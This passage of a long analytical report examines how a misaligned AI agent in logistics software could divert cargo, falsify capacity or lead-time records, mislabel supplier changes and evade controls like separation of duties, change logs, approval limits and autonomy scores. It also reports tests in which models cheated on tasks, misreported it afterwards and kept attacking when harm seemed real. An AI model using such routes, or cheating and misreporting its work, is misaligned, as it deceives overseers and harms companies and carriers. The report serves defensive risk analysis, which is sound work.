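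Knowing a release code may be enough to misuse it, so an AI that can only read release codes could still contribute to a cargo diversion by passing one to somebody else. Restricting an AI agent to reading records would prevent it from changing freight rates and capacities, but would not remove this risk.

Physical measurements can reveal what paperwork conceals because they don't depend on records that somebody may have altered. OCCRP describes a case in which police in Costa Rica noticed that a container's weight did not match the declared figure. Among the ornamental plants inside, they found 5,048 packages, most of them containing pure cocaine. This was smuggling rather than a diverted delivery, but a weighbridge could also reveal that goods are missing from a container.

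### Outages at Ceva and Blue Yonder

On 29 July 2026, a cyberattack disrupted eight European warehouses run by Ceva, one of the world's largest logistics companies. SecurityWeek's *Ceva Logistics Operations Disrupted by Cyberattack* reports that Ceva told affected customers on 1 August that goods stored there were not shipping. FreightWaves' *Cyberattack on Ceva Logistics warehouses in Europe impacts retailers* reports that Ceva has more than 1,000 warehouses and that its transport operations continued normally.

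The Record reports that the hackers had reached two systems that processed orders from a distribution centre used by the Dutch online retailer bol. Bol's own systems were unaffected, but it stopped exchanging data with Ceva as a precaution. Products at the affected sites temporarily disappeared from sale, and some orders were late or cancelled. According to bol (2026), recovery at one warehouse was taking longer than expected on 6 August.

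The effects varied with how easily a retailer could use another building. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, moved work away from two smaller distribution centres, according to *Zalando geraakt door CEVA-incident, geen klantdata gelekt* (Nieuws.nl, 2026). Customers of the department store De Bijenkorf fared worse, as orders placed around 10 August would not arrive until 4 September, according to *Cyberattack causes delivery delays at De Bijenkorf* (Van Rompaey, 2026).

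A ransomware attack on the software supplier Blue Yonder in November 2024 disrupted services that supported demand forecasting, automated ordering and warehouse management, according to RH-ISAC's *Blue Yonder Software Hack Impacting UK Grocery and FMCG Stores*. The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost its usual warehouse systems for fresh food and ran on backups, but its systems for frozen and long-life food were unaffected, according to a spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reports that the attack also disrupted staff scheduling at Starbucks, where managers used manual workarounds.

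In both cases, the retailers could have had accurate plans and still been unable to ship their goods. A misaligned AI that controlled such a system could cause the same kind of stoppage by refusing to work or by shutting the system down. The stoppage would affect many goods at once, but the AI would have little control over what happened next, because people would choose the substitutes. The AI would also be exposed within days, so it would have little reason to cause a stoppage if it hoped to keep its position.

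Outages could make other interference easier, since staff working from backups may have fewer records to compare. Keith Lewis of Verisk CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft, similarly said thieves know that normal verification may be under pressure during holidays. None of the reports on Ceva or Blue Yonder describes thieves exploiting an outage.

### Why changes at the execution stage differ

If an AI lowers a forecast or alters a pack size, the change has no effect until other programs use the number, which took months at Nike. Changing a carrier or delivery address can redirect a truck the same day, even if the plan and all its inputs are correct. The AI can also choose exactly which goods to divert, whereas nobody chose which shelves Target Canada's wrong records would leave empty or overfull.

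To be this precise, the AI has to act again for every shipment. At the FBI's average value per theft, it would take more than 3,400 thefts to equal Target's Canadian loss for a single year, though the comparison is rough because only part of that loss came from bad records and forecasts. An AI trying to cause widespread waste would probably achieve more by changing a few upstream settings, but one trying to obtain a particular consignment would need access to execution.

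Each diverted shipment also leaves evidence in several places. The warehouse has a record of the goods leaving, the truck may have sent its location, and the customer does not receive the goods. The carrier may have a booking it never made, or no booking for a load it expected. These records belong to different companies, and a misaligned AI inside one company could not normally edit them all. The alleged thieves in the federal case also removed tracking devices from the cargo, which software cannot do.

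In all these thefts, people drove the trucks, unloaded the pallets and found buyers. A misaligned AI that wanted to possess or sell the goods would need similar help, and its helpers could be caught or report it. But it might need no accomplices to delay or waste the goods, because an honest driver will normally take a load to the address on the paperwork. The FBI describes drivers in some thefts as partly unaware of what they were doing.

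The thieves also had to deceive a shipper or broker to obtain a load, whereas an AI agent authorised to book carriers would already have the access it needed. Its bookings would come from a genuine account, so checks designed to detect impostors could miss them. The FBI advises companies to confirm shipment requests and pickups through a second channel before releasing a load. This would also help against a misaligned booking agent if a person or an independent system does the confirming and the customer, not the agent, supplies the address.

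## Surveys and company documents: what AI agents may change, and how agents have behaved

An AI agent with permission to book carriers would not need the false identities that cargo thieves use, so it matters how many companies have granted that permission. Surveys show roughly how widely companies use AI in logistics, but they contain little about what the AI is allowed to change. Most of the detail on permissions comes from software vendors, who have an interest in making their agents sound both capable and safe.

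### How far companies have adopted AI

About 44 per cent of companies use AI in their supply chains and 35 per cent use it in procurement, according to *From Copilots to Enterprise Transformation* (2026) by BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects. BCG reports that fewer than 25 per cent have mature AI at scale in the supply chain, and that about 30 per cent see measurable value from it in planning. It says most companies still focus on master data, forecasting and limited automation.

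BCG drew on two surveys from 2025, one with 1,250 respondents and another, on supply chain planning, with 181. It gives no separate figure for the statement about what most companies focus on. Adoption has probably risen since then.

This focus matters because master data and forecasts are two of the control points that a misaligned AI could use. When BCG asked which uses of AI had made a difference to planning, the most common answer was "self-healing master data", at 30 per cent. The term presumably means software that finds and corrects wrong records. Automated planning processes followed at 28 per cent, agents that assist planners at 23 per cent and forecasting at 18 per cent. If these figures come from the smaller survey, each has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points, so the order of the first two could easily be due to chance.

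A company that uses AI only to tidy its records may therefore have given it write access to lead times and capacities. In the two-route network, a single false capacity figure moved 40 pallets a week. An AI at an early stage of adoption could influence the plan as much as one that a company describes as autonomous.

Companies forecast much wider use in the future. BCG expects planners to spend 30 per cent of their effort on routine planning and execution in 2030, down from 70 per cent today, as agents take over that work. According to Microsoft, the research firm Gartner predicts that companies will resolve 60 per cent of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. BCG and Microsoft both sell services that would benefit if these predictions came true.

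### What named agents may do

Vendors' general statements often leave an agent's permissions unclear. In May 2026, for example, SAP (2026) announced more than 60 supply chain agents that take "guided action within defined business guardrails". Descriptions of single products are more specific. The table draws on the companies' own accounts: product announcements from SAP (2026) and Blue Yonder (2026), Microsoft's documentation, a press release from the logistics company DHL (2025), and an SAP (2026) guide that gives planned release dates.

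| Agent or feature | What it works on | What it does | Level of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP planning summaries | Forecasts, stock targets and solver results | Explains the results in ordinary language | Reads |
| SAP Production Planning and Operations Agent | Release of production orders | Finds missing materials and suggests workarounds | Recommends |
| Microsoft Procurement Agent | Purchase orders | Proposes changes based on suppliers' emails | Acts after approval |
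| The same agent's follow-up emails | Messages to suppliers | Drafts messages, or sends them if an administrator turns this on | Acts after approval or alone |
| SAP Receiving Assistant (planned for September 2026) | Goods receipts | Creates receipts automatically | Acts, approval not specified |
| Blue Yonder Network Supplier Ordering | Purchase orders | Writes orders under rules that users set | Acts, approval not specified |
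| DHL's HappyRobot agents | Appointments, status calls and warehouse coordination | Handle calls, emails and messages | Act alone |
| Agents connected to Microsoft's Dynamics 365 | Almost any record or form | Create, change and delete records | Act alone within an assigned role |

The last entry, Microsoft's server for agents, has the widest reach. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to other software. An earlier version, which Microsoft scheduled for retirement in 2026, offered 13 fixed tools. Microsoft says agents on the new version can perform nearly any function available to a human user, including filling in forms and selecting buttons. An agent sees only the data and actions that its security role allows. A purchasing role might limit it to orders and suppliers, but an administrator could also assign a role that covers lead times or permitted routes.

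The documentation shows what a company can allow, but it doesn't show how many companies do so. ERP Today's *Microsoft Dynamics 365 ERP MCP Server Lets Agents Move from Supply Chain* reports one example, Coca-Cola Beverages Africa, which Microsoft cites as using the server to run planning cycles autonomously. The article doesn't specify which decisions the agents make, or whether anyone reviews a plan before the company sends out orders.

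The Procurement Agent has much narrower permissions. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)* describes how the agent reads a supplier's email and decides whether the supplier is confirming an order or asking to change it. For a change, the agent finds the order and shows which fields would differ. It then assesses the effect on stock, production and customer deliveries, and labels the change "Has impact" or "No impact". The purchaser decides whether to apply the change.

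An agent of this kind can still influence the order. Suppose a supplier asks to deliver 20 of the region's 100 pallets a week late, and the agent wrongly labels the delay "No impact". The purchaser has little reason to look further, because Microsoft presents the label as a way to identify changes that are safe to accept quickly. Microsoft also tells purchasers to review every email and the detailed impact before accepting a change. Doing so every time would catch more errors but save less time.

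Microsoft says that Farmlands Cooperative, a rural supplier in New Zealand, uses the agent for half of its emails about purchase orders and expects to save about 20 hours a week. Staff approve the changes based on the agent's summaries.

Microsoft also warns companies to control their data permissions, so that nobody can manipulate business data to influence the AI. For example, the Procurement Agent's label depends on the stock figures, so an AI that could edit those figures could change the label without modifying the agent, much as a false capacity figure changes the answer of a solver that works correctly.

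Blue Yonder's descriptions of its agents have changed within a year. Blue Yonder (2025) said that companies could automate the agents' recommendations "with human approval". Its 2026 announcement describes AI that generates purchase orders under users' rules, and an agent that speeds up the approval of supplier orders. Hof (2026) reports in *Supply chain operations turns agentic* that Chris Burchett, who leads the company's generative AI work, told an interviewer in June that its agents had moved from monitoring and analytics to "more autonomous actions". How often a person still checks an order probably depends on each customer's rules.

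DHL's agents mainly communicate with people by email and phone. In late 2025, DHL described deployments aimed at hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of minutes of calls a year. The agents work autonomously, according to FreightWaves' *DHL partners with Happy Robot for AI-efficient operations*. An agent that schedules appointments can affect when a truck unloads, but it has no obvious way to change how much a company orders or which route it uses. DHL's forecast of industry trends raises the possibility of agents with larger powers, which could reroute shipments and adjust transport capacity in real time, according to MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously* (September 2026).

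### Scoring an agent's autonomy

Companies need some way to decide how independently each agent should work. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a score that a company can calculate from an agent's activity. They distinguish authority, which is what an agent may decide, from autonomy, which is how independently it decides in practice. The score measures autonomy, using two rates:

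initiative rate = tasks the agent created for itself / all its tasks

consultation rate = tasks on which it consulted someone / all its tasks

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate).

The weights w₁ and w₂ add to 1, and a company can choose them to suit the work. Suppose an agent carries out 20 tasks, creates 15 of them itself and consults a planner on 4. Its initiative rate is 0.75 and its consultation rate is 0.2. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.78. The company could set an acceptable range of scores for each kind of work and investigate when an agent's score falls outside it.

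Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in a ten-week version of the Beer Game. Their instructions gave each agent one of five levels of autonomy. From lowest to highest, the user drives all decisions, collaborates, acts as a consultant, approves only risky steps, or only observes. They varied the level for one company at a time and kept the other three at the middle level. They ran each combination of company and level 12 times, for 240 runs in total.

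Higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor (p = 0.028) and higher costs for the retailer (p = 0.018). The results for the other two companies were not statistically significant. Neither significant result would remain so under the strictest common correction for testing four companies, although a combined analysis supports a trend along the supply chain. The experiment can't show whether human review prevents bad orders, because the simulated user approved every request.

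In a fifth of the runs, the instructions told an agent to let the user drive all decisions, yet few scores were low. The average was 0.83 and the lowest was 0.33. Telling an agent to consult people is evidently a weak way to make it do so. Trumpler and colleagues warn that a company can't guarantee an agent will stay within the range set during development once it is in operation, and they recommend continuous monitoring.

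The score has a more basic weakness as a defence against a misaligned AI, because it counts every task equally. Suppose people assign an agent ten tasks, and it consults them on nine harmless ones but not on the tenth, in which it records North's capacity as 40. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, which looks like very close supervision. A company would get more protection by listing the changes that require approval whatever the agent's score.

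### Ordinary checks on records and payments

Companies already have checks to catch mistakes and fraud by employees. Most compare information from two people or sources, so they become weaker when one agent supplies both.

Separation of duties prevents one person from completing a transaction that they could abuse. For example, the employee who adds a carrier to the master data isn't allowed to book it. Microsoft's server gives agents no access to the forms for assigning security roles, creating users or setting the rules on separation of duties, so an agent can't use those forms to expand its own permissions. But an administrator could still give it too many permissions at the start. An agent allowed to edit capacities and to firm planned orders could record North's capacity as 40, run the plan and release the orders without a second person having to review them.

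*How Model Context Protocol (MCP) Changes the Way We Use Dynamics 365*, by the consultancy Arctic IT, says that security roles, data validation and approval workflows still apply when an agent uses the software. This is consistent with Microsoft's documentation, but a typical validation rule would only check that a capacity is a permitted value, so it would accept both 40 and 80.

A company could instead divide the duties between two agents. This meets the wording of the rule, but the rule works for people partly because an employee who wants to commit fraud has to persuade a colleague to join in. Two agents that run on the same model might already share an aim, so neither would need to persuade the other. Using different models, or keeping a person in one of the two roles, would preserve more of the protection.

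Approval limits require a manager's consent for large transactions. They protect purchase orders and bookings, and they work best against inflated quantities. A forecast of 140 pallets instead of 100 raises the region's freight bill by 4,160, which might exceed a limit. The false capacity figure raises the bill by only 160 and creates no unusually large order. If the same agent writes the summary the manager reads, a false explanation may lead the manager to approve a large order.

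Change logs cover every control point, if the software records the change. Blue Yonder promises a log of every forecast change, override and approval, with the values before and after. In its announcement, the company says that the log distinguishes the actions of planners, managers and executives, but doesn't mention agents as a separate category. Microsoft lets an agent work under either its own identity or a human user's. If a log recorded only the user's name, an investigator could mistake the agent's change for the user's. Giving each agent a separate account would prevent this. SAP sells a registry of all the agents in a company and planned to add central control of their identities and access in the third quarter of 2026.

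Accounts departments usually compare the purchase order, the goods receipt and the invoice before they pay a supplier. This check helps catch differences from the ordered quantities and agreed prices. SAP's guide describes assistants for ordering, receiving and invoicing. SAP planned to release the Invoicing Assistant in June 2026 and the Buying and Receiving Assistants in September.

Suppose the region orders 100 pallets, the supplier delivers and bills for 100, and 10 go missing before they reach the shelves. A receipt for the 90 that reached the shelves would not match the invoice. If an agent records 100 instead, the order, receipt and invoice all match. The supplier won't object, because it was paid correctly. Suppliers are a better check on underpayment, which they will usually query.

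Invoices also can't show that a recorded capacity is false, so someone has to check it with the carrier or against the contract. If the same agent maintains the record and corresponds with the carrier, the company could lack an independent answer.

A stock count would reveal the 10 missing pallets, because someone looks at the shelves. But counts protect the stock balance less well if the agent that posts receipts also chooses which products to count or enters the corrections. A company could reduce this risk by selecting some products at random and having someone else enter the results.

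Finally, a company can halt an agent. By default, only two agent platforms can connect to Microsoft's server, and an administrator has to add any others to a list, so removing a platform from the list should cut off its agents. Halting best protects bookings and other execution steps, because an agent has to repeat those changes for each shipment. It does less for master data, where an earlier change stays in effect. If an agent recorded North's capacity as 40 last month, the solver will keep sending 60 pallets through South until someone corrects the record.

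Halting agents is more disruptive when people would have to take back more work. At Farmlands, they would have to take back about 20 hours of work a week, if the estimate is right. A company whose agents ran entire planning cycles might hesitate longer before halting them.

### Misconduct in tests and real use

A misaligned AI might respect all of these limits until it had a reason to break one. The best evidence about how current models treat limits comes from outside logistics.

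The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find hidden text, called a flag, within set limits. It defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. Every model it checked for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from 475 test runs per model.

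| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, so the three GPT models may not differ. Newer models may have higher or lower rates.

The models were trying to complete their assigned task, so these results are evidence about shortcuts more than about hidden aims. In logistics, an agent told to reduce late deliveries could take an equivalent shortcut by lengthening the promised delivery times. Some analysts at Target Canada improved their in-stock figures in a similar way. The tests suggest that a company should not rely on written instructions alone to stop an agent from changing a setting that would improve its score. They don't show how often an agent would attempt this in planning software, where the rules and opportunities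 are different.

The institute also asked the models about their conduct afterwards. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described their actions as allowed. If a company finds a strange lead time in its records, the change log would be a better source than the agent's account.

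In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which Claude took misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises that may have had effects outside the test. The company then edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it recognised that real harm had become more likely.

Some of Anthropic's findings are reassuring. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it published the transcript so that others could check the analysis.

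The incidents are weak evidence about how a purchasing agent would behave, because it has no instruction to attack anything. They are more relevant to whether an agent would stop if it suspected that its actions had real consequences. At least one model that suspected this continued anyway, so a company that tests an ordering agent in a simulation can't assume that the agent will become more careful once the orders are real.

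Separate case studies by Anthropic are more relevant to the control points in logistics. They include agents that altered records, hid a code change and coached a person acting on their behalf. Some involve what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model follows a motive of its own against the user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker. In logistics, an agent could alter a record by changing a lead time, or steer a purchaser by mislabelling a supplier's request. Case studies can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Anthropic also reports substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its earlier blackmail tests.

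None of this evidence, including the simulated supply chains, shows a model planning to influence the movement of goods. In the Beer Game experiments, the agents' strange orders looked like poor or short-sighted decisions, with no sign of a separate aim.

### One model in many companies

An AI that controls one company's planning can move only that company's goods, but the same model may work for many companies. Blue Yonder has more than 3,000 customers. SAP and Anthropic plan to make Claude a primary reasoning capability across SAP's AI products, including those for procurement and supply chains. If a model had an unintended preference, such as a tendency to order slightly too much, that preference might affect its decisions at every company that used it.

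Small biases of this kind would add up across companies, while ordinary errors largely cancel out. Suppose 1,000 companies of equal size have independent forecast errors, typically 10 per cent each. The typical error in their combined forecast is 10 per cent divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.3 per cent. If a shared model raises every forecast by 2 per cent, planners at any one company would probably not notice, because the change is only a fifth of their typical error. But it is about six times the typical error in the combined forecast. Suppliers would see a real increase in orders, and the bullwhip effect could enlarge it further up the supply chain.

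The same arithmetic makes the bias easier to detect for anyone who can see many companies at once, such as a software vendor that can compare its customers' forecasts with later sales. In practice, forecast errors are not independent, because a recession or a hot summer affects many companies together, so a shared bias would stand out less clearly than in the example. A vendor could still compare customers who use the model with customers who don't.

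Trading partners might notice even without such data. Suppose 50 companies have the same two routes as the region, and one carrier runs North for all of them. Each company normally sends 80 pallets a week through North, so the carrier handles 4,000. If the shared model recorded North's capacity as 40 for each company, the carrier would lose 2,000 pallets a week, half its trade. Each company's plan would still have a valid optimality certificate, but the carrier would have good reason to call its customers. South's carrier would gain those pallets and have less reason to ask questions.

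Differences between companies also limit what one model could do. Vendors don't all use the same model. Microsoft's Procurement Agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to write its emails, and Blue Yonder is training its own agents based on Nvidia's Nemotron models. SAP also offers models from Mistral, so even its customers won't all depend on Claude. Each company also sets its own roles and approval rules, so a model that can edit capacities at one company may be limited to drafting emails at another.

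Routes and costs also differ between companies, so a false rate of 105, which moves 40 pallets in the two-route network, might change nothing in another. To cause a precise joint outcome, such as a shortage of one product in one city, copies of a model would need to calculate different changes for each company and know what the other copies were doing. Anthropic saw no attempt at coordination in its incidents, but each involved only one copy. A shared model could more plausibly have a wide effect through a crude preference for larger orders or a particular carrier, because this requires no communication between copies.

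Correlated changes would not prove misalignment, because a shared model could repeat one unintended mistake at hundreds of companies. Models often make the same mistakes, such as leaving capacity limits out of a formulation. A sudden rise in orders would at first affect a supplier in much the same way whether it came from a mistake or from misalignment.

A vendor could withdraw a faulty model from all its customers at once, which is faster than correcting hundreds of human planning teams. The false records would remain, and each company would have to find its own. All the customers would also lose their agents on the same day, much as several retailers lost Blue Yonder's services at the same time in November 2024.
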